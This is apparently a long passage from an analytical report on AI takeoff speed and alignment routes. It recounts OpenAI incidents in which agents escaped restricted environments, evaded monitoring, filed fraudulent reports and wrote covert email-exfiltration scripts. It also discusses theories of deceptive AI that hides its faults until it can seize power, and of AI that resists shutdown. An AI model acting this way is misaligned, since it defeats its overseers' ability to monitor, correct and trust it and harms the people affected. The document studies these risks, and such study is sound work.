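OpenAI's response was costly and fairly quick once its leaders understood what had happened. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI did this partly because of the attack and partly because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity abilities under the company's own risk framework.

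OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered all training and testing in which models use tools. It now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

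If this works as intended, OpenAI could detect a failure and decide to stop within about an hour, a tiny fraction of the doubling time even if capability doubled every 12 days. On June 27 the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to establish that the alert was false in order to continue. But the system can speed up responses only to misbehaviour that it detects.

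The September incident was an early test of these changes. A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, although OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its defences. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. After internal safety tests, OpenAI also reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

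The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes when they published their findings on October 22. OpenAI announced the next day that it had resumed training more than three weeks earlier, so outsiders had no chance to comment on that decision before it took effect.

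The two training pauses add up to about 25 days, or a fifth of the current doubling time. Neither stopped all of OpenAI's research or bound its competitors. They gave OpenAI time to repair known weaknesses, but they were far too short for a government to write a law or for researchers to solve a hard alignment problem.

Disclosure improved too, partly because of outside pressure. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on OpenAI agents that had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that by September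 16 the company had a new reporting process and had disclosed six more incidents. An Australian official's email from that week cites deadlines of six business days for incidents ready for disclosure and twelve for those needing a minor investigation.

By October 16, OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most had happened in May or June, and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later. The latest occurred on October 6, when an AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. OpenAI listed that incident within ten days, but had taken 83 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach.

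That comparison may overstate the improvement. A list published in mid-October can't include an October incident that OpenAI won't discover until January. Even if half of October's incidents take three months to find, detection will look fast because the list includes only those already found. The age of the incidents OpenAI discovers in 2027 will be a better measure of how much detection has improved.

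In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 graphics chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search around 50 petabytes of records for older cases, as Information Age reported. The search covers agent tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A search this large would have been hard to do by hand, so AI can shorten the detection stage as well as the research that follows. But the search began only after the Hugging Face attack, when many of the incidents were already months old.

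In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations deep access to its models and internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, one of them, will assess alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Evaluators with this access could learn of a failure before its effects reveal it. The agreements also fulfil a commitment OpenAI made in a voluntary White House accord, so the incidents weren't the only cause.

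OpenAI disclosed another failure on November 18, this time only a few weeks after it happened. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them or sent anything. OpenAI suspects the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, a fix for one problem had created another.

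## Whether a gradual takeoff is necessary, and whether it is enough

Trial and error, AI help with safety research, and warning signs would all fail if AI capability jumped far enough. But a gradual takeoff is necessary only if nothing else could keep AI safe, and there are at least three other possibilities. AI systems might learn good enough values from human writing, researchers might work out a theory of alignment before takeoff begins, or developers might stop before they build anything dangerous. A gradual takeoff also might not be enough. Several people who take smooth progress seriously have described how it could still end in disaster.

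### Good values from the start

In their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* quotes their introduction, where they claim that it will be easy to instil human values in AI even if it thinks too fast for people to supervise directly. If so, a fast takeoff would be much less dangerous, because the values would be in place before supervision fell behind.

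Pope explained the reasoning in the comments on *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), a critical response by Nate Soares of MIRI. Pope and Belrose think that human values are easy for a model to learn and to base decisions on, so a model should become aligned before it learns enough to be able to destroy civilisation. This argument depends on the order in which a model learns things, which a sudden jump in capabilities needn't change. Suppose one training run takes a model from harmless to dangerous in a week. If the model acquires stable good values on the second day and dangerous abilities on the sixth, the result is safe, even though nobody studied an intermediate system.

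Soares replied that an AI will certainly work out what people want, but won't necessarily care. He imagined training an AI to think like the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI might copy his habits of thought so well that it reasons, as he would have in its place, that it isn't human and should work out its own motives before helping the strangers who built it. Pope answered that Soares had missed the point, because the essay was about values that guide a model's decisions and not just facts it knows about people. Neither of them cited an experiment that could settle which kind of learning comes first.

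The order of learning may also depend on the type of AI. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* points out that a language model starts by predicting human text, so it produces what it expects a person to write. A system that learns mainly from rewards imitates people only if imitation has been rewarded. Belrose and Pope argue that training would dismantle a secret plan to kill people, because it could put the same circuitry to better use. But a person can hide a desire for years without the brain overwriting it, so their argument can't hold for every way of learning.

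A sudden jump is a particular problem for optimism based on values learned from human text, because a new training method is one of the likelier causes of a jump. Those values might survive a jump in an ordinary language model but be missing from a system trained differently.

More recent views from inside Anthropic support part of Belrose and Pope's case. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, gives separate odds for three ways training could go catastrophically wrong. At the start of 2024, he gave a 5–10% chance to the first, in which learning to predict text is enough to produce a misaligned model. He gave 10–15% to the second, in which reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona (a character the model has learned to play). He gave 20–25% to the third, in which reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, rewards a system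 for gaining money and influence. By 2025 he had cut the first estimate to 1–5%, but he still considered the third the most worrying and thought developers had barely begun to encounter it.

If we take the middle of each range and treat the three as independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 37%. Lowering the first from 7.5% to 3% reduces this only to 34%, because the good news concerns the stage of training that Hubinger worried about least.

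He also gives a reason values learned from people may not last. A weak model that misbehaves tends to act like a villain from fiction about AI, which is easy to spot. A stronger model could instead play a character based on its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. Training for high performance would favour that character because it is more capable, and no human text shows what its values would be.

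Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, is more hopeful. Early in 2025 he was nervous because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on coding tests and lied. Over the following months, new Claude models did steadily better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Fairly simple changes to the training data made a large difference. Leike warns that training a model to be malicious would be just as easy, and that alignment is still in "easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models do.

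Leike finds current models easy to steer, though he was writing six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He doesn't rely on their good behaviour lasting all the way to superintelligence. He wants to hand the harder problem of aligning superintelligence to a trustworthy AI that is as good as people at alignment research. He expects the transition to that AI to look "pretty continuous", but he worries that faster progress could leave too little time. So even he counts on a gradual takeoff for the stage that matters most.

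### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares makes the main argument against relying on early good behaviour. He predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI starts to perform well in areas far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but its good behaviour fails to carry over to them.

His reason is that training corrects capability and alignment differently. Many training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and when a false belief leads a system to make wrong predictions, training corrects the belief. No comparable process pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended. A system with the wrong goal gets no correction if it behaves well in every situation it meets in training.

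Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company called OpenMind. It trains a system to let certain characters in video games switch it off, to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the system starts to generalise. Its training against wishful thinking still holds, because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere, but it is no longer willing to be switched off, because staying on helps with almost any goal.

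His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and an appetite for food and sex was among the traits that helped them do so. When people became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they invented contraception instead of pursuing reproduction for its own sake.

Soares says the sharp left turn doesn't require an AI to improve itself, since humans outdid other animals without redesigning their own brains. He expects a leap in capability, but his explanation would work almost as well without one, because a system that improves smoothly can also reach the point where it stops behaving well. If he is right, a gradual takeoff is not enough for safety, and good values early on can't make up for the lack of one.

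The prediction is hard to test. Soares lists in advance some evidence that wouldn't reassure him, such as models handling moral questions as well as they handle any others. He concedes that people who doubt him may go on doubting until it is too late, because most of the warning evidence he expects has already appeared. He might change his mind if systems passed certain levels of capability without a turn, but he doesn't specify the levels. That makes it hard to share his confidence, though it doesn't show that he is wrong.

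Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the analogy. The essay won a $50,000 first prize from the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. Pope argues that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Humans got around this by handing knowledge down through culture.

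He estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution. Before culture, nearly all of this learning was lost, so progress sped up enormously once people could pass some of it on. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large model rather than training billions of short-lived learners and throwing away the results, so there is no comparable store of wasted learning that could suddenly be put to use.

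Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AI might speed up AI research or AI systems might gather their own training data very quickly. He considers the second riskier, because what a model values depends more on its data than on its architecture. But he expects alignment methods to carry over in both cases. He lists eight methods, including training on human feedback, and predicts that none of eleven recent technical advances would ruin any of them. He invites researchers to test this prediction on a random selection of the 88 pairs. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, which a new design could change completely.

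*Thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* would add that all eleven advances concern one kind of AI. Developers would also usually have to reapply an alignment method to each new model. Chen and colleagues carried fixes over to larger models, which supports Pope on modest increases in size, but they had to retrain each model. After a big jump, developers might not get the chance to retrain the model before it became dangerous.

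Pope's critics accept much of his history but deny that it makes evolution irrelevant to forecasts of AI progress. He says that people who understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and see that it doesn't apply to AI, should stop citing evolution in those forecasts. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons, since the exact mechanism nearly always differs. A commenter on Pope's essay noted that humans had a second leap, when farming societies pulled far ahead of other human groups. People had already been passing on culture for a long time, so Pope's explanation doesn't obviously account for this second leap.

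*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* identifies a larger gap. Science needs people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them, but Pope deals mainly with sharing, which language models already do well. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense without any outside check. An AI that could do this in every subject might move far beyond its training data on its own. It would then face choices its training never covered, as people did after they invented contraception.

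According to the essay, public models couldn't yet do this to any significant degree, and AI had not independently proved any long-standing conjecture. That evidence is now dated, because OpenAI's long-running model has disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. But mathematics is a favourable case, because software can check a formal proof and nothing similar exists for military strategy or law.

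The essay ends mostly pessimistic, but it attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise AI systems. Under close supervision, people can keep correcting an AI's behaviour as its abilities grow. When an AI learns alone for long periods, its experience corrects its beliefs but not its goals. On that reading, whether a sharp left turn happens depends on how developers train and use AI, as well as on how its abilities grow.

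### A theory in advance, or an early stop

Soares's preferred answer is to understand intelligence well enough beforehand. He calls alignment a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, not an extraordinarily difficult one. He thinks it is harder than usual because people probably have to master the field before they have had much time to work with general intelligences. A sound theory would still hold after a sudden jump in capability, since nobody would need to test it on an intermediate system.

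He sees two obstacles. Research into how AI systems work will probably reveal ways to make them more capable before it shows how to align them, so the theorists could bring on the danger they are preparing for. First theories also tend to fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics passed every test for two centuries but was wrong at very high speeds. Physicists could revise it, but if a theory of AI failed when a system first had the power to overthrow people, there might be nobody left to revise it.

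Hubinger describes a more practical version, which he calls "one-shotting" alignment. Developers would design a training process that they trust to produce an aligned model even when they can no longer judge the result. They would first test the process on deliberately misaligned models, so that they know the right answer. He also hopes that researchers will learn to read a model's internal workings. A more capable model may be better at behaving well during a test, but it isn't clearly better at keeping its awareness of the test from showing up in those internal workings.

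The hardest part is supervising AI on tasks with no clear right answer. Leike reports that his colleagues spent a good part of 2025 looking for ways to do this and made little headway. A theory doesn't need a slow takeoff, but it does need many years of work before takeoff begins. Two people who agree about how gradual takeoff will be could therefore disagree about whether there will be time for this route, if they expect takeoff to start at different times.

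The third alternative is to stop in time. Whether that would work if AI jumped in ability depends on what triggers the stop. If developers plan to halt when their tests show a dangerous ability, a system could jump past that level between tests. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* also warned that a misaligned system could pretend to have levelled off at about human ability until it was far stronger. A stop at a limit fixed in advance, such as a maximum amount of computing power, avoids both problems if the limit is low enough and nobody finds a much more efficient training method.

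Some researchers think this kind of effort would make a great difference. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with enough political will for international coordination and large investments in safety, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. His estimate is about what governments and companies choose to do rather than how AI capability grows.

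### What a fourth route does to the odds

In the earlier illustration, the three main routes all fail in 30% of cases. Adding a fourth route that succeeds 30% of the time in any takeoff, independently of the others, cuts the chance that every route fails to about 21%.

| | Three routes | With the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one works if takeoff is gradual | 94% | 96% |
| Chance that at least one works if it is not | 14% | 40% |
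| Overall chance that all fail | 30% | 21% |
| Reduction from making a gradual takeoff 0.1 more likely | 7.9 points | 5.6 points |

With a 40% chance of success in the other takeoffs, a gradual one is no longer necessary for safety, though it would still greatly improve the odds. The fourth route could combine several ideas. If early good values, a theory and a timely stop each had an independent chance of about 11%, there would be the same 30% chance that at least one works.

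How much the fourth route helps depends on how often it succeeds when takeoff isn't gradual. Suppose it still succeeds 30% of the time on average, but 40% of the time in gradual takeoffs and under 7% in the rest. The chance of total failure then falls only from 30% to 27%. Values learned from human data could easily follow this pattern if a jump came from a new training method that used little human data. A theory finished in advance seems less exposed to this problem, but few people would put its chance of success anywhere near 30%.

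### Gradual takeoffs that end badly

Christiano, who proposed the economic test for slow takeoff, also wrote one of the best-known accounts of a gradual failure, *What failure looks like* (2019). In its first half, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. Reported crimes, for example, are easier to measure than actual crimes, and it is easier to measure whether people feel well informed than whether they are. Each AI system does its job by the standard it has been given, but over time the standards drift away from what people care about, and society loses the ability to correct its course. In the second half, some AI systems learn to seek influence because doing so helped them in training. They behave well as long as that helps them gain influence, until a war or some other shock sets off a wave of failures that nobody can contain.

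Neither half requires a sudden jump. More time doesn't obviously help with the first, since people would spend it relying more heavily on the same measures. The best reply is that people already cope with misleading measures. When a hospital improves its waiting times by neglecting its sickest patients, journalists, courts and the patients' families eventually notice. AI could help them as much as it helps the hospital. But this reply assumes that some AI systems give honest advice about matters people can't check, and getting them to do so is the problem alignment was supposed to solve.

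*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, does not even assume that AI systems misbehave. Economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can do this work more cheaply, the pressure to look after people weakens, and each institution that drifts away from serving people makes it harder for them to rein in the others. *Continuity Assumptions* sketched a similar outcome in 2022, in which individual systems are almost perfectly aligned but people still end up powerless, with no idea what is going on.

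A slower takeoff helps with this danger only if people use the time to change the rules, because the danger depends on competition and the distribution of power. Well-aligned AI systems could warn their users. If everyone had an adviser far better than any lawyer or economist, people could see the trend, and a gradual takeoff would give them years to vote or bargain against it while they still had power. But they might still be unable to stop it. A firm that keeps its human managers when its rivals don't may go bankrupt, however good its advice.

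Arnold (2025), in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, grants the optimists nearly everything, leaving out only a global halt and a full solution to alignment. He assumes that superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat kind and that experiments on near-human AI are informative about slightly stronger systems. He also assumes that people build defences that catch any AI trying to grow explosively, and that the Earth becomes a protected zone. He still guesses that most biological humans die, or die out, within about 10 to 80 years, though he calls 80 very unrealistic and says he is very uncertain about the whole subject.

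The cause is selection among digital minds, which are easy to copy and change. If even one lineage wants to expand as fast as possible, its descendants will take a growing share of resources, and those that devote fewer resources to kindness will outgrow the rest. At first this harms nobody, because the solar system has plenty of unused matter. Once all the matter is in use, a lineage can grow further only by taking from others, and humans would be the slowest and weakest owners of anything worth taking.

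A faster takeoff leaves less time to respond to an expansionist lineage. Suppose the lineage starts with a millionth of what everyone else has combined, and gains on them by 10% a year. It would take 145 years to catch up, which is long enough for the others to notice and respond. Arnold expects superintelligent societies to change hundreds or thousands of times as fast as human ones. At a hundred times the pace, the lineage would catch up in under a year and a half.

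He considers the best reply, that superintelligent beings who cared about kindness would see this coming and agree to prevent it. He accepts that this would work if they did it early, while they were still dominant. In the calculation, they would only have to restrain a rival a millionth of their size. So the outcome depends on whether they set up a lasting safeguard in time. A commenter defended muddling through on different grounds, without claiming that it would probably work, arguing that someone who saw the first steam engines in 1712 might have foreseen mills, ships and trains, but not everything that followed, and that trying to plan for all of it could have made matters worse.

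Arnold's scenario also shows that a gradual takeoff can lead into a period that is anything but gradual.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one group could gain overwhelming power without a sudden jump in capability. A lead matters more when progress is faster. Suppose one developer is 180 days ahead. If capability doubles every 120 days, its AI is 2.8 times as capable as its nearest rival's. If capability doubles every 12 days, the same lead is 15 doublings, which makes its AI about 33,000 times as capable.

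Rivals could reduce that lead by copying published work, hiring staff, stealing models or joining forces. The leader would also need time to turn software into physical power. These replies are much stronger when progress is slow, because spying and factory building don't automatically speed up along with AI. Kokotajlo's argument therefore shows that continuity isn't enough, but it gives much less support to the claim that a takeoff could be both continuous and slow and still give one group control.

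People could also cause a disaster deliberately. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* assumes for the sake of argument that control has an easy technical solution, but still expects out-of-control AI because somebody will choose not to use that solution. Some people care so much about a goal that they will build an AI with the same goal. Others think it is wrong to make minds that only serve, and still others would release an AI just to see what happens. The outcome would then depend on whether defence is easier than attack.

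In the discussion of *Continuity Assumptions*, the essay's author suggested aiming for a world in which no single AI is ever able to kill everyone, as is the case today. A critic replied that defenders would have to succeed against engineered plagues, attacks on power grids, the seizure of military hardware and much else, while obeying laws and not fully trusting their own AI. Armies are also unlikely to give even a friendly AI free access to their nuclear computers. If there were seven such threats, and defenders had an independent 90% chance of being ready for each, they would have only a 48% chance of being ready for all seven. The critic noted that this overstates the danger, because one gap wouldn't necessarily be fatal. A gradual takeoff gives defenders more time to prepare, but doesn't ensure that they will.

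### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Critics often say that optimism about AI depends on a gradual takeoff. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares faced the reverse objection to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that anyone who builds superintelligence with anything like current methods will cause human extinction. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, wrote in her review that the book's case relies on a sudden leap in capability that it barely defends. The philosopher William MacAskill made a related criticism, arguing that if many intermediate systems come first, people can learn from them and use them to help align their successors. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier that the book's argument doesn't need an explosive takeoff.

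The central difficulty the book raises is the first critical try, which Yudkowsky had already described in *AGI Ruin*. A gradual takeoff also leads to a first critical try, so Harms has a point.

Yudkowsky had explained the reasoning at more length four years earlier, in comments on Christiano's essay about takeoff speeds (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that a slightly weaker system comes before every dangerous one, but thought this often made no practical difference. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost could, but it wasn't much use as a warning.

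He applied this to deception. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave, because people would catch it. One that can hide everything has no such reason. Suppose an AI would gain *G* by seizing power and lose *L* if it tried and failed, and that its chance of success is *p*. It gains on average by acting only if

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If the AI would lose 99 times as much from failure as it would gain from success, the threshold is a 99% chance of success. The AI behaves perfectly as that chance, *p*, rises smoothly from 90% to 98.9%, then acts when *p* reaches 99.1%.

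Yudkowsky added that people might misread the intermediate systems. An AI that partly understands its situation would start avoiding whatever its operators object to, and the operators would probably conclude it was becoming better behaved. If they recognised the danger and stopped, he expected someone else to continue.

The reviewers' strongest argument is against the assumption that every AI waits for the right moment. If 100 separately trained systems each had a 1% chance of badly overestimating their prospects, there would be a 63% chance of at least one premature attempt, which people might survive and learn from. Copies of one model would tend to make the same judgment, so the number of different models matters more than the number of copies. A gradual takeoff makes such attempts possible but doesn't guarantee them, while a sudden jump rules them out almost completely.

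Both sides are therefore partly right. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need a jump to show that people will face a first critical try, or that it could go badly. They come much closer to needing one to show that it is almost certain to go badly, because intermediate systems would give people chances to learn, which the book's title doesn't allow for.

### Which route needs which property

The table compares the routes on three things they might need. Visible failures have a separate column because an AI system could hide its faults in any kind of takeoff.

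| Route | No large jump | Enough calendar time during takeoff | Visible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Needed | Needed, though AI labour can shorten each cycle | Needed |
| AI help with safety research | Needed while AI is useful but still controllable | Needed less if AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research | Needed to catch mistakes in the AI's work |
| Warning signs | Needed | Needed, most of all for new laws | Needed |
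| Good values from human data | Not needed if the jump keeps the same kind of training | Not needed | Not needed if the values come before dangerous abilities |
| A theory ready in advance | Not needed | Not needed, but the work takes years before takeoff | Needed only in deliberately misaligned test models |
| Stopping early | Needed if the stop waits for a test result | Needed unless people have agreed the limit in advance | Not needed if the limit is fixed |

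The first column supports part of the original argument, since a large jump could undermine all three main routes. The alternatives are less vulnerable, but none looks reliable enough to make a jump acceptable.

The other two columns show that the outcome depends on more than one variable. A continuous takeoff can be too fast for a government to respond to, even while AI researchers keep up with much of the safety work. A takeoff can also be continuous and slow while AI systems conceal their faults, in which case trial and error and warning signs both fail. The alternatives depend on further variables, such as how far good behaviour carries over to new situations, how many years remain before takeoff, and whether companies and governments would agree to stop. The failures that Christiano, Kulveit and Arnold describe could follow even a continuous, slow takeoff with plenty of visible failures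 along the way.

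## Evidence on whether AI progress will stay gradual

A large jump in AI capability could undermine all three main routes, so it matters how often technologies jump and whether AI has already done so. The speed of AI progress needs separate evidence, because AI is starting to do AI research, which could make progress much faster without any jump.

### Jumps in the history of technology

Large jumps happen, but not often. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends, including bridge spans, the power of explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers called a jump large if it equaled at least a century of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point broke with it.

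*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps of more than ten years of progress on the previous trend, which came from 63 events. Only ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century. Some jumps were far larger. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive, though apparently no clear gain in energy per dollar.

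About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied contained at least one large, robust jump. This is closer to an upper limit than an average, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. The implied odds for AI depend on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. The average trend had 0.001 such jumps a year, which suggests about a 1% chance per decade. But AI developers set records far more often than bridge builders do, and 1.4% of the new data points in an average trend were large, robust jumps. If a takeoff contained 20 record-setting models and each independently had a 1.4% chance of being such a jump, the chance of at least one would be about 25%.

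AI's history looks smooth on this measure. Between 1984 and 2018, chess programs made no jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current AI boom, wasn't such a jump either, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with.

But measuring jumps in years of progress makes fast-moving fields look smoother than they are. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, a ten-year jump means 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. A jump from a model that can do 16-hour tasks to one that can do work that takes a person a 40-year career would be about 12 doublings, or four years of progress. AI Impacts wouldn't count that even as a moderate jump. The smooth record in chess is therefore weak evidence about whether today's language models could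 make a dangerous leap.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve people expected. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which keeps getting steeper until it is vertical. A trend can also change pace without a jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the growth in land speed records went from 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year, yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series.

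Shah and colleagues argue that jumps should be rare in a field with thousands of researchers and billions of dollars, because the work splits into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one still leaves the rest to solve. If solutions can replace each other, overall progress is the sum of many separate advances, and the lucky and unlucky ones tend to average out. Researchers also take the easiest gains first. The argument is weaker if somebody finds a radically different way to train models, since a new method may improve at its own rate and start well above the old one. Shah and colleagues think this is unlikely but don't rule it out.

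### Sudden abilities in language models

Language models sometimes seem to acquire a skill all at once. Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If dangerous abilities arrive this way, testing one model would give no warning that the next will have them.

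In the dispute that followed, which Shah and colleagues review, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) attributed most of the apparent jumps to how answers were scored. Most of the cases they examined used multiple-choice questions or exact matching, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose a correct answer has ten words and a model gets each word right with probability *p*, independently. Its exact-match score is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 50% to 80%, the score rises only from 0.1% to 11%, but another 15-point rise in *p*, to 95%, brings the score to 60%. A measure that gave partial credit would show steady improvement.

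Sparse data can also make gradual improvement look sudden, for example when researchers test only five models across a huge range of computing power. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that they could accurately predict abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

This is only partly reassuring, because people often care about all-or-nothing results. A password with nine of its ten characters correct still doesn't work. Shah and colleagues concede that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after the surprise. To get a warning, a developer must know in advance which measure to watch and at what level the dangerous ability would start to work.

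The stronger evidence for continuity is that on most tasks where researchers have reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. One was GPT-3 on mathematical word problems, and another was GPT-4 on a test chosen to trip up larger models. Each leap came with roughly a tenfold or greater increase in training compute, so a model of intermediate size might have scored somewhere in between.

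Broad averages are easier to predict than single skills. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power the model needed. But Owen (2024) found errors of up to 20 points when he used broad benchmark results to predict the performance of models with ten times the computing power, so a larger model's abilities could still come as an unpleasant surprise.

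A future threshold could still matter more than any past one. For example, an AI system might need a certain level of coherence to carry out long plans, and gain many abilities together when it reaches that level. Step-by-step reasoning has a similar threshold, since asking a model to reason this way helps only above a certain size. But the scores of models that reason step by step rise smoothly with size, and the threshold is just the size at which reasoning starts to beat answering directly. Shah and colleagues expect most thresholds to have similarly little effect on overall progress.

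### DeepMind's three tests in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's plan, which Shah and colleagues published in April 2025, can tolerate surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. AI developments since then have been a harder test of the plan than the data available when it was written.

Broad AI capability has stayed close to its recent trend. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, on which the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 since September 2024. Inputs also grew quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Neither series suggests that capability stopped tracking its inputs. However,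 Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster per year after April 2024 than before.

Scores on a narrower benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, have risen far more steeply. It consists of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions.

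Part of this leap could come from scoring, as in the exact-match example, because modest gains at each step can greatly increase the overall success rate. As a simplified example, suppose that solving an environment took 20 correct decisions in a row. A model that made 77% of its decisions correctly would succeed 0.5% of the time. At 94%, it would succeed about 30% of the time, and at 98%, more than 60% of the time.

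The result of the size test depends on the harness. On the standard one, no model went straight from failing to succeeding reliably. But with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day, so testing it only on the standard harness would have underestimated it by 37 points. Shah and colleagues had warned that most studies of emergence keep the surrounding software fixed, and that if outsiders discover a better way to use a released model, many people could gain abilities that nobody has tested for safety.

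The leap on ARC-AGI-3 does much better on generality, because Epoch's broad index hardly departed from its trend in the same months.

The frequency of emergencies is more worrying, because the plan assumes they are rare. OpenAI interrupted its work at least three times in 2026, once to deal with its long-running model, once after the attack on Hugging Face, and once after the September incident. That is close to routine for one company. These surprises concerned how models behaved more than how capable they were, although Astra's possible cybersecurity abilities were part of the reason for the summer pause.

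### How AI could speed up its own progress

Even if AI never jumps, it could improve very fast by doing AI research. Shah and colleagues describe this with a growth equation from the economist Charles Jones:

*(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ*

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, the left side is its growth rate, *I* is research effort, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if it is lower, the rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

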